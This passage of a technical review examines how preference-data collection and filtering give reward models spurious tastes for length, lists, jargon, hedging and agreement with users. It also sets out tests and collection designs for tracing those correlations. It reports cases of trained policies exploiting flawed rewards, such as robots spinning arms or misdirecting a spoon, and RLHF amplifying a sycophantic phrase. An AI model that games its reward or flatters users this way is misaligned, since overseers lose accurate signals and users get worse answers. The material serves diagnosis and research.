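| Win rate of the version with a list | 51% | 71.5% | 74% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 comparisons before the removal, so 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs. So few pairs had such a large effect because they were the only comparisons that showed how a list affects the label, and the list won all of them. Thousands of ordinary comparisons in which lists sometimes lost would presumably have diluted the effect. When a feature rarely differs between the two responses, a few unrepresentative comparisons can determine its weight.

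Unplanted correlations can have a large effect too. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the same Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench. It chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more formatted, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer was longer or more formatted. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models are close to chance on this last, hardest part.

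In these figures, style affects the choice slightly more than correctness does. When styles match, the odds of a correct choice are 2.4 to 1. A style advantage for the correct response multiplies those odds by about 3, and a disadvantage divides them by about 3. In open preference datasets, the longer response wins only 56–63% of comparisons (odds of at most 1.7 to 1), according to earlier counts that Wang and colleagues cite. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because RM-Bench changes formatting as well as length.

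Reweighting the training pairs, without adding any new ones, raised accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench by 14.2 points. The same weights also helped models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that they reflect something about the data and not just one model's quirks. However, the weights came from RM-Bench's own questions, so some of the gain may be specific to that test. They also don't show whether certain pairs favoured style because of the raters' taste, the response generators or a filter.

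### Which biases persist in recent reward models?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

In newer reward models, the old preference for longer answers has often reversed. For primary-school maths problems, Fein and colleagues generated a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then expanded the correct answer to 477 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at recognising the original correct answer, but picked the expanded one much more often. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

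This makes the Skywork-Reward-V2 result from the section on filtering harder to interpret. A penalty on length would raise the score on the hardest part of RM-Bench and lower it on the easiest part. Accuracy on the easiest part would therefore help show whether the new model ignores style or has learned to penalize it.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also reports that standard reward models give markedly lower scores to longer maths answers. But that comparison pools answers to different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer answers.

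Other biases have persisted:

- **Hedging.** All five models tended to score a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Agreement with the user.** Where the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model would otherwise have got right, the three Skywork models sided with the user 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The fourth recent model did so 58% of the time, and DeBERTa 63%.
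- **Position.** Accuracy varied by 2–28% with where the correct option appeared in a list.

The team also found that rewards depend on which language model a response sounds like. For 4,800 responses written by a mix of 24 models, it calculated how probable each response was under one language model compared with a panel of others. A response that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5, for example, shares some of that model's style. The correlation between this relative probability and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

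Data collection could easily produce this pattern. If one model's responses win most of their comparisons, its phrasing becomes a predictor of winning. However, the test didn't control for answer quality. If Qwen2.5 writes better answers than the other models on the panel, text that resembles its answers may deserve a higher score.

### What optimisation adds

Training a policy against the reward widens the gap between what raters want and what they get. For the training objective given at the start, the best possible policy is

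$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\tau}$$

If a feature adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the reward and is independent of everything else that affects the reward, training multiplies the odds that a response has the feature by $e^{b/\tau}$. With the bonus of 0.18 for jargon and a reference model that uses jargon in 20% of its responses, the trained policy uses it in 59% when $\tau=0.1$ and in 89% when $\tau=0.05$, although raters would choose jargon only 54.4% of the time.

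*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general condition: a feature becomes more common exactly when responses that have it get a higher average value of $e^{r_\theta/\tau}$ than those that don't. This average gives extra weight to very high rewards, so a few responses that earn them can make a feature more common even if it lowers the average reward. A feature that the reference model never produces can't become more common this way, however large its reward bonus.

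Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Beyond Reward Hacking* by planting a phrase in the preference data. Each prompt contained a question and the user's hesitant but correct guess at the answer. The preferred response began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of comparisons, and the rejected response began with it in the other 20%. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and a policy against that reward model, then generated 50 responses to each test prompt. For 92.67% of the prompts, all 50 responses contained the phrase. If the policy had used the phrase independently in each response with 80% probability, this would happen for about one prompt in 70,000.

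Reinforcement learning was only partly responsible. The policy had already trained on the preferred responses and tended to use the phrase by default, though the paper doesn't report how often it did so at that stage. But the reward model clearly mattered, because the share fell to 63% or 20% with reward models trained to depend less on the phrase. Since the user's guess was always right, the experiment shows the policy using a phrase more often, not agreeing with errors.

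Zhang and colleagues found that the use of bold text and lists increased more when the reward model kept scoring new responses from the policy as it changed than when the policy trained once on a fixed set. Each round of scoring gives the policy new examples of whatever the reward model currently overvalues.

### Near-perfect accuracy and a wrong reward

Research on robot control had already shown that test accuracy can be misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot runs. They computed every label from a known true reward, so no rater's taste affected the labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

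| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the robots' failing behaviour above the successful behaviour, so in that sense the robots' training had worked. In the feeding task, most recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance rather than a smaller absolute distance, and the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The two measures agreed on almost every recorded run, but the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

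In the reaching task, the arm's speed was slightly correlated with success, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The robot then spun its arm far faster than in any recorded run, which produced a large reward despite the small weight. A language model could exploit length in a similar way, because it can write answers much longer than any in the dataset.

These reward models were small networks that took measurements such as joint angles as input, so we can't infer from them how badly language reward models would fail. But their failures show that a reward model can learn the wrong thing from data with gaps in coverage, even when every label is correct.

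### Other explanations for a taste for length or lists

At least three explanations compete with collection. Raters may really like long or structured answers. Longer answers may carry more information, so that length serves as a stand-in for it. Or the reward model may have inherited the preference from its pretrained language model. These explanations predict different results:

| Source of the reward model's taste for length | Raters compare an answer with a padded copy | Same labels, different pretrained model | More labels of the same kind | Different collection procedure, same raters |
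|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' own taste | Prefer the padded copy | Taste stays | Taste stays | Taste stays |
| Information in longer answers | Don't prefer it | Taste stays | Taste stays | Changes if length becomes less informative |
| Pretrained model | Don't prefer it | Taste changes | Taste fades | Little change |
| Collection procedure | Don't prefer it | Taste stays | Taste stays | Taste changes |

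Real cases will often mix these sources, but the predictions help in reading the evidence.

Raters' own taste best explains why reward models favour lists. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose lists about as often as the reward models did, even when the responses weren't supposed to differ in any other way. Taste doesn't explain why the models favour jargon and vagueness, unless the people who labelled the training data had quite different tastes from the people in the study.

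Much of the effect of length probably comes from the extra information in longer responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides a response's appeal into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. On this view, padding shouldn't make a response more appealing. The 60.1% preference for longer versions may still be consistent with this, because those versions weren't pure padding. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should do at least 30 minutes a day and that stress reduction involves cortisol, which some readers would want to know.

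A preference for informative answers can still lead to errors. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested how well models judge answers about images. In the original test data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had relied heavily on informativeness, which the original mix of test cases had hidden.

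The clearest evidence that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining concerns values rather than style. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The pretrained models showed the same difference before any preference training.

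The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but no further. With 106,000 comparisons from another collection, it mostly disappeared. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after about 100,000 comparisons. Under the inheritance explanation, the gap should fade with more data, whereas a nonzero selection term would remain however much data a team collected.

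Christian and colleagues didn't test length or formatting, but there are hints that inheritance matters there too. In the planted-list experiment, the reward model trained without any bold text still chose the bold version in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, which is only just distinguishable from chance. The three Skywork models also agreed with mistaken users at different rates, which may reflect their different pretrained models, since they share a training procedure. But they also differ in size, and the smaller Qwen model sided with the user nearly twice as often as the larger one.

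### Has anyone changed only the collection procedure?

To trace a reward model's bias to data collection, a team would have to change one step of collection, keep the raters, pretrained model and training method the same, and measure how the bias changes. No published study appears to have done all of this for length or formatting bias with human labels.

Existing datasets differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of the collection procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferred responses were 36% longer than the rejected ones in AlpacaEval, a test of chatbots, but only 13% longer in UltraFeedback. They suggest this is because UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score specific qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving one overall preference. That is plausible, but the two datasets also used different prompts and responses. *On the Role of Citations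 in Preference Data* (2026) found that its raters' preferences about length differed from those in another dataset. It lists the raters, the collection setup and the responses as likely causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

Some experiments do isolate the labelling step. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. Labels based only on the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and a task description raised the gain to 1.1 points, and access to search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. The labelling procedure therefore affects the reward model, but the team didn't report whether it changed how much weight the model gives to length or style.

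*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected preferences for responses that already had ratings, and compared reward models trained on the preferences with reward models trained on the ratings. But it used a different kind of reward model for each kind of label, and compared only overall performance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) had people label the same 500 pairs of behaviour clips under three conditions. This is close to the right design, but the aim was to make people's choices fit an assumed model of preference. In one of its two experiments of this kind, the researchers also came to doubt that the groups of raters were comparable.

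The nearest equivalent for language is the UltraFeedback experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, although it used computed labels and two qualities that both affected the reward.

The most direct demonstration comes from the robot simulations. In one variant, Tien and colleagues had the simulated user skip any pair in which both runs scored below a threshold. This rule doesn't depend on which run won, so the selection term is zero. The resulting reward model had test accuracy at least as high as one trained with every pair labelled, but the robot trained on it performed far worse. Many annotation projects have a similar rule. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, removes comparisons with invalid responses.

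## How can one tell that a correlation came from the collection procedure?

Few developers will run a controlled experiment on their own collection procedure. More often they have a finished dataset in which, say, longer responses win 60% of comparisons, and they want to know whether raters prefer length or the procedure favoured it. The dataset alone can't show which, however large it is. A real preference for length and a filter that favours comparisons won by the longer response can produce identical records, as the result from Bareinboim and colleagues implies.

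Telling the cases apart requires an extra assumption or extra data. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, work out how strong the assumption must be. An analyst can recover an average effect from selected data if and only if no two populations allowed by the assumptions have different average effects but produce the same selected data. If there is no unmeasured confounding, this condition holds, for example, when selection keeps or drops each kind of record entirely and the logarithm of each probability density is a polynomial. A polynomial's values on any small interval determine it everywhere, so the visible part of a distribution determines the missing part.

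Nobody knows such a formula for human taste, and the theorem concerns numerical outcomes rather than wins and losses. But the cruder assumption that taste changes gradually sometimes helps. The fifty-word check described earlier leaves a dataset with losers of every length but no winners under fifty words. Raters' preferences could change abruptly at fifty words, but a filter is a much more likely cause. Most filters don't leave such a sharp cutoff. For example, a judge that favours length shifts win rates smoothly, just as a human taste for length would.

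### What the final dataset can show

The simplest check is to count how often the response with more of some feature wins. The longer response won 59.8% of comparisons in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V, two of the image datasets that Li and colleagues examined.

Findeis and colleagues rank traits by a statistic they call strength. If a trait differs between the responses in a share $q$ of comparisons, and the response with more of it wins a share $w$ of those, then with the responses in random order

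$$\text{strength} = q\,(2w-1)$$

On LMArena the strength is 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness. Strength depends partly on how often a trait differs between the two responses, so these figures don't necessarily mean that users care more about formatting than about facts. If a trait differed in 70% of comparisons, a win rate of 62% would give a strength of 0.17. A trait that differed in only 20% of comparisons would need a win rate of 77% to reach 0.11. Ranking by strength can also hide rare features that a reward model can learn from a few unrepresentative comparisons, so it helps to look at $q$ and $w$ separately.

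A second check is to train a model to predict the labels from the responses alone, without the prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that only counts words will be right 80% of the time. High accuracy therefore suggests that some feature of the responses predicts the label, but that feature may be a legitimate reason to prefer a response. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt to a simple text-based predictor did not consistently improve it. They suggest that responses often reveal what the user asked for. For example, an answer that begins by planning a trip to Rome for under $1,000 shows the destination and the budget, so a model can estimate its relevance without the prompt.

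Li and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained with images still relies on the shortcut. They divided test data from other sources into comparisons that their text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The model trained with images was, on average, 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group. Some gap would appear even without a shortcut, because wrong labels and confusing questions tend to cause errors in both models. But the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points depending on the training and test data, and differences that large are hard to attribute to confusing questions alone.

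One can also withhold the prompt from a trained reward model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement from reasoning tasks and found that reward scores barely changed, whereas altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot. This is evidence about what the reward models learned, but it doesn't show whether they learned it because of the raters, the responses or a filter.

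### Finding features nobody thought to check

Counting works only for features that somebody thinks of. Movva and colleagues' method finds candidates automatically, in four steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network must reconstruct each difference using only a few of 32 features, about four per comparison. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.
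3. Give a language model five comparisons in which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. Repeat this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. A second language model applies each description to 300 other comparisons, and the researchers keep the one whose results correlate best with the feature. They drop the feature if even that correlation isn't statistically significant.
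4. Estimate how each feature relates to winning, with the difference in length held constant:

$$P(\ell=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma\,\Delta)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value, $\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta$ is the association of interest. The constant $\alpha$ accounts for any advantage the response in first position has.

Only the last step needs labels, so a team can run the first three before paying for labels, to see which preferences it could measure with its responses.

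Predictions from the 32 features reached an average AUROC of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. These describable features therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one of the features active in the comparison, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 47 features that predicted the labels and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

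These tests show that the features describe the labels well, but not why the features predict winning. The regression holds length constant but not quality, so explaining the penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment required reading the examples. Because length is the control variable, the method provides no new information about length itself.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read batches of examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. Running the code on every example gives exact counts. The researchers test each pattern's association with the label on one part of the data, correct for the number of tests, and keep only the patterns that pass again on the other part. Code is easier to check than a verbal description and gives the same answer every time, but it can't express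 a pattern such as a condescending tone.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on RewardBench 2 and found that length and formatting dominated the patterns in one subset. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161 with the label. They present the patterns as known biases of reward models, but a refusal is often the correct response to a safety question, so the test's designers may have intended this association. In another subset, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. That could mean the subset had no such patterns, or that it had some that a line of code couldn't express.

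For ordinary text classifiers, UNMASK has a further stage in which a language model edits a text to remove the pattern while preserving its meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. In film reviews, which serve as a useful control, particular words predicted whether a review was positive, with average odds ratios of about 5. Yet none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test had a significant effect on the classifier when the edits preserved the review's sentiment. The words were part of how reviewers expressed the opinion that the label records, so a strong association can be both real and harmless. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this stage on RewardBench 2, where it would have tested a model's reliance on the patterns rather than the raters' taste.

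### Comparing kept and discarded records

A team that saves the data it discards can see what each filter did. In the table, 1,000 comparisons, each between a longer and a shorter response, pass through three hypothetical filters.

| | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Win rate for longer | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 500 | 500 | 50% | – |
| After a check for rater agreement | 400 | 400 | 50% | 0 |
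| After a check by an automatic judge | 280 | 120 | 70% | +0.85 |
| After removing very short winners | 280 | 100 | 74% | +0.18 |

The changes add up to the total selection term of 1.03, most of which comes from the judge. Without the discarded records, the team would see only the last row.

The same counts give a direct estimate of the selection term for any one filter:

$$\hat b = \log\frac{\text{longer wins kept}}{\text{longer wins before}} - \log\frac{\text{shorter wins kept}}{\text{shorter wins before}}$$

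For the fifty-word check, this gives the 0.41 calculated earlier, with a standard error of 0.09. Even 120 records are enough to show that the filter treated the two kinds of win differently.

However, a team should estimate the selection term separately for each type of prompt, and for different levels of quality if it has recorded them, because dropping comparisons can change the mix of prompts. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of 500 coding comparisons and 50% of 500 everyday ones, or 60% overall. If the team drops 400 everyday comparisons at random, the longer response wins 67% of the rest. Within each type of prompt, the team kept wins by longer and shorter responses at the same rate, so the selection term is zero and the increase comes only from the change in mix.

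If raters actually prefer longer responses, the longer response will win more than half of the comparisons before any filtering. A filter can then amplify that preference, as when a rule requiring three raters to agree raises a 60% win rate to 77%. A filter that raises the win rate from 50% to 60% has instead created the correlation, although the selection term is nonzero in both cases.

Published work rarely makes this comparison, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares reward models trained with and without a filter that removed the 10% of samples on which raters differed most. The filter raised the RewardBench score from 92.7 to 93.7. A benchmark score can rise while a spurious correlation grows, so counting how often the longer and shorter responses won among the removed samples would have been more informative here, and would have taken less compute than training a second model.

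Discarded records can show only what happened after labelling. They contain no labels for pairs the team never sent to raters, or for pairs of answers that users read without voting.

### Using a random audit sample

A random audit sample fills part of this gap. The team draws comparisons by chance from everything available, has its usual raters label them under the usual instructions, and keeps every label. With 400 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is

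$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. If the longer response wins 60% of the main dataset and 50% of the audit sample, the gap is four standard errors. The main dataset's own sampling error hardly matters if it contains tens of thousands of comparisons.

*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) notes that larger samples tend to reduce sampling error but not selection bias. A small audit can therefore correct a much larger dataset.

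Smaller gaps need larger samples. A 3-point gap reaches two standard errors only with about 1,100 comparisons. Rare features are even harder to test. If only 10% of comparisons differ in jargon, a sample of 400 contains about 40 useful ones, and the standard error for jargon is 8 points. Relying on few raters also raises the standard error. If 20 raters label 20 comparisons each, and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 labels provide as much information as about 138 independent ones. The standard error is then 4.3 points, which makes a 10-point gap less clear.

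If raters prefer longer responses, the audit sample will show the same 60% as the main dataset. But 60% in both could also mean that longer responses tend to be better. The audit also can't detect problems introduced before the stage at which the team drew the sample. A sample drawn from labelled comparisons tests only the later filters. A sample drawn from all possible pairs of the collected responses also tests how the team paired them and which pairs it labelled, but not where the prompts came from or which models wrote the responses.

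### Tracing a correlation to individual comparisons

An audit can establish that something went wrong without showing which comparisons caused it. Influence functions can help find them by estimating how a reward model's loss on a trusted validation set would change if one training comparison had slightly more weight. A comparison that would raise the loss may be part of the problem.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They planted a length bias by changing 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and used a validation set whose winners were both helpful and concise. Influence functions identified the changed labels with an AUROC of 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that scored each comparison. The AUROC was 0.711 for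 a planted bias towards sycophancy.

They then ranked the original labels in the same way. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Influence scores are therefore a good way to decide which records to inspect first. If most of the suspicious labels came from one rater, batch or filter, a team would also know where to look next.

What counts as suspicious depends largely on the validation set, though. If the set contains only concise winners, the method will tend to flag comparisons where a long response won, including those where raters preferred it for its length. Min and colleagues found that as few as 50 validation comparisons could be enough, but that an ordinary validation set worked less well than one built to expose the bias. With a validation set from HelpSteer2, a different dataset, AUROC fell to 0.620. So the method can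 locate the labels behind a pattern that someone has already defined as a bias, but it can't establish that the pattern is a bias.

### Changing one thing and asking people again

The most direct way to test whether a correlation with length is spurious is to change a response's length while holding its quality fixed, then ask raters which version they prefer. Raters have to make this judgement because showing the two versions to a reward model, as in the experiments on jargon and vagueness described earlier, tests only what the model has learned.

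The difficulty is in holding quality fixed. Someone who inspected 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits found that 94 preserved the original label, and those were edits to short texts with a clear right answer. Lengthening an answer can add information or make it clumsier. One precaution is to edit in both directions. Suppose that a longer response gains $b$ in log-odds and that any edit costs $d$, because the edited text reads less naturally. Then the log-odds that the edited version beats the original are

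$$\text{lengthened: } b-d, \qquad \text{shortened: } -b-d$$

$b$ is half the difference between the two. If lengthened and shortened versions each win 45% of the time against the original, raters dislike the editing and are indifferent to length. A team that tested only lengthened versions would wrongly conclude that raters dislike long answers. The calculation assumes that lengthening and shortening do equal damage, which is worth checking by having people rate how natural both versions sound.

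Together, this test and an audit sample can roughly divide a correlation into its sources. Suppose the edited versions differ in length about as much as ordinary pairs do, and the longer response wins 52% of those comparisons, 56% of comparisons in the audit sample and 62% in the main dataset. The corresponding log-odds are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.49.

- Taste for length accounts for 0.08.
- The next 0.16 reflects differences that come with length in the responses the team generated, mainly in quality.
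- The last 0.25 comes from choices that the audit avoided, such as a filter or a rule for pairing responses.

The division is approximate, since log-odds averaged over easy and hard comparisons don't add up exactly. With a sample of 400 comparisons, each part would also be uncertain by at least 0.1.

Another intervention keeps the responses and changes the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a response's fit to its prompt from artefacts, such as length or bold text, which depend on the responses alone. In ordinary data, fit and artefacts can coincide so closely that no analysis of the labels can separate them. Showing the same two responses under a prompt from another example removes the difference in fit but leaves the artefacts, so any remaining preference estimates how much the artefacts matter.

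Liu and colleagues used this idea to build training data, recording every pair of responses unrelated to the prompt as a tie without asking raters. Using the test as a diagnosis does require raters. If they like length for its own sake, some of them should still choose the longer response when neither answers the question. If they are indifferent but a reward model trained on their dataset scores the longer one higher, the model has learned something other than their taste. But raters may also choose almost at random between two irrelevant answers, which would hide a real taste. The test will also miss a taste that depends on the prompt, such as a liking for jargon in answers to technical questions. And some properties that don't depend on the prompt are not superficial. For example, a false statement about history is still false under a prompt about cooking.

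The third option is to keep both the prompts and the responses and change who judges them. In MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues measured a strength for verbosity of 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert labels, 0.37 in both samples of crowdworkers' labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's labels. Since everyone judged the same pairs, differences in the prompts or responses can't explain the gap between groups. Experts may care less about length, but strength also falls when raters declare more ties or choose less consistently. The preference that all the judges share could come from a common taste for length or from the longer answers being better, and adding another group of judges can't distinguish the two.

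Having the original pool of raters label the final dataset again exposes a bad filter only some of the time. If raters had no real preference within each pair and chose at random, the longer response would win 60% of pairs under the labels left by the fifty-word check but 50% under the new labels, and the drop would reveal the filter. If they chose for good reasons, they would mostly choose the same way again. The filter removed pairs in which the shorter response was better, so the longer one really is better in 60% of those that remain, and the new labels would match the old ones without revealing the filter.

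### Which test to use

The tests that need least data are good for finding suspects, and those further down the table can say more about the cause.

| Test | Data needed | Result if raters really like the feature | False conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count winners with the feature, or discover features automatically | Final dataset | The feature predicts winning | A feature that predicts winning must be one that raters like, or must be an artefact |
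| Predict labels without the prompt | Final dataset | Prediction may work well | Anything predictable without the prompt is superficial |
| Compare records before and after each filter | Discarded records and their labels | The feature wins more than half the time before any filter | A changed win rate proves that the filter invented a preference |
| Compare with a random audit sample | A few hundred new labels, or more for rare features | The audit shows the same preference | Agreement between audit and dataset proves taste |
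| Rank comparisons by influence | Final dataset, a reward model and a trusted validation set | Honest labels may look suspicious | Every suspicious label is an error |
| Change the feature and ask raters again | Edited responses and new labels | The version with the feature wins | A clumsy edit loses because raters dislike the feature |
| Show the responses under an unrelated prompt | New labels for mismatched prompts | The feature may still win | Everything that ignores the prompt is spurious |
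| Give the same comparisons to another pool | New labels from other people | The preference may change with the pool | Agreement between pools proves that length matters for its own sake |

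## Which collection designs avoid the problem?

Several of these tests work only if the team prepared for them before labelling began. A team can't compare kept and discarded records if it deleted the discarded ones, or compare two rater pools that never judged the same items. Planning can also prevent some correlations, but no single design prevents them all, because each removes a different causal link.

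### Assigning prompts at random

When people judge answers to their own questions, their aims and expertise affect both the prompts they write and the labels they give. Assigning each prompt to a randomly chosen rater removes the rater's influence on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this kind of random allocation across a representative population the gold standard.

The writer's own label is still useful because only the writer knows for certain what they wanted. A team can therefore collect two labels per comparison, one from the writer and one from a randomly drawn rater. If the writers of niche medical questions choose the answer with more jargon 75% of the time and random raters choose it 55% of the time, the gap comes from who is judging, because both groups see the same answers. This design requires twice as many labels.

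In the HH-RLHF case study, full randomisation raised accuracy on mismatched comparisons by 5 to 10 points and lowered it on matched ones by 2 to 3 points. The experiment relied partly on synthetic labels, so full randomisation still needs to be tested with human raters.

One objection is that people judge poorly on topics they did not choose. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' ratings of their own conversations with ratings from outside labellers. In about a third of cases, the user sided with the minority of labellers against the majority. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders often misjudged the emotions that authors reported in their own texts, though they did better when they were demographically similar to the author. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026),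 human judges agreed on 94.4% of answers to ordinary prompts but on only 40.0% of answers to personalised ones. The second figure has a margin of error of 43 points, so it is very weak evidence.

The objection is a good reason to keep the writer's label and to ask writers to state what they want. For technical prompts, a team can randomise among qualified raters only. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues set stricter requirements for raters of code, science and multilingual prompts than for raters of general ones. A rule like this makes the choice of rater depend on the type of prompt again, but the team can also send some everyday prompts to the programmers. In the earlier example, programmers' taste for length doubled the credit for length on code. Their choices on everyday prompts would have revealed that taste.

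Liu and colleagues describe designs that choose the comparison and the rater together, based on whose answer would be most informative. These designs can reduce the number of labels needed, but they link raters to prompts unless every qualified rater has some chance of receiving each comparison.

### Giving the same items to several raters

In crossed assignment, several raters or pools judge some of the same items, as in MultiPref. Differences in the prompts or responses can't explain differences in how raters judge those shared items. But the same number of labels covers fewer comparisons, because each repeated label could have gone to a new one.

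Disagreement between pools means little unless we know how often people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 comparisons a second time and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". A person who has an 80% chance of picking the response they favour each time would match their earlier choice 68% of the time, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Two pools with identical tastes and the same level of noise would therefore disagree on about 32% of items. A team can measure this baseline by giving some items to the same rater twice, or to two raters from the same pool.

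### Varying length and quality separately

Longer answers can still be better under random assignment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the way to separate features like length and quality is to change how teams produce responses. In their experiments, accuracy on mismatched or shifted comparisons fell as overlap shrank, and the more elaborate architectures stopped helping when there was no overlap.

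Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions over passive data collection. A team would generate pairs of responses that differ in one chosen feature, concentrate on the features whose effects are least certain, and balance the comparisons across demographic groups. It would also ask raters to briefly explain their choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present this as a direction for research and did not test it.

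The simplest version has a two-by-two layout. For each prompt, a team prepares four answers: good and short, good and long, bad and short, and bad and long. It then pairs each long answer with each short one. Let $\lambda$ be the log-odds that length adds and $\kappa$ the log-odds that quality adds. The log-odds that the longer answer wins are:

| | Shorter answer is good | Shorter answer is bad |
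|---|---|---|
| **Longer answer is good** | $\lambda$ | $\lambda+\kappa$ |
| **Longer answer is bad** | $\lambda-\kappa$ | $\lambda$ |

When the two answers are equally good, quality cancels and the log-odds are $\lambda$, so the team can read the length effect from the win rate. In the other two cells, $\kappa$ is added once and subtracted once, so the average of their log-odds is also $\lambda$. If $\lambda=0.2$ and $\kappa=1.5$, the longer answer wins 55% of the comparisons between equally good answers, 85% when it is better and 21% when it is worse. A dataset that contained only good, long answers paired with bad, short ones would show only the 85% win rate.

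The layout also tests the Bradley–Terry model. The average log-odds in the two equal-quality cells should match the average in the other two, even if length matters more for good answers than for bad ones. A mismatch would mean the model doesn't fit, or that the prompts and raters are too varied to pool. If the true $\lambda$ is 0.2, about 400 comparisons of equally good answers would put the estimate two standard errors from zero.

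For more than two features, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest the average marginal component effect:

$$\text{AMCE}_k=\int P(\ell=1\mid z_k=1,\;z'_k=0,\;z_{-k}=z'_{-k}=z)\;m(z)\,dz$$

Only the first response has feature $k$, and the two responses share all their other features, $z$. The analyst has to choose the function $m(z)$, which gives the weight of each combination of those other features. If longer answers win for stories and lose for summaries, the result depends on how much weight stories and summaries each receive.

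In this design, an answer's length no longer depends on its quality, its topic or the model that wrote it. The design is expensive because somebody has to prepare and check four answers for each prompt. When Meta collected preferences about images for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it made correcting responses optional for annotators because of a trade-off between volume and quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use crowdworkers to judge their vagueness pairs because the pairs often required specialist knowledge.

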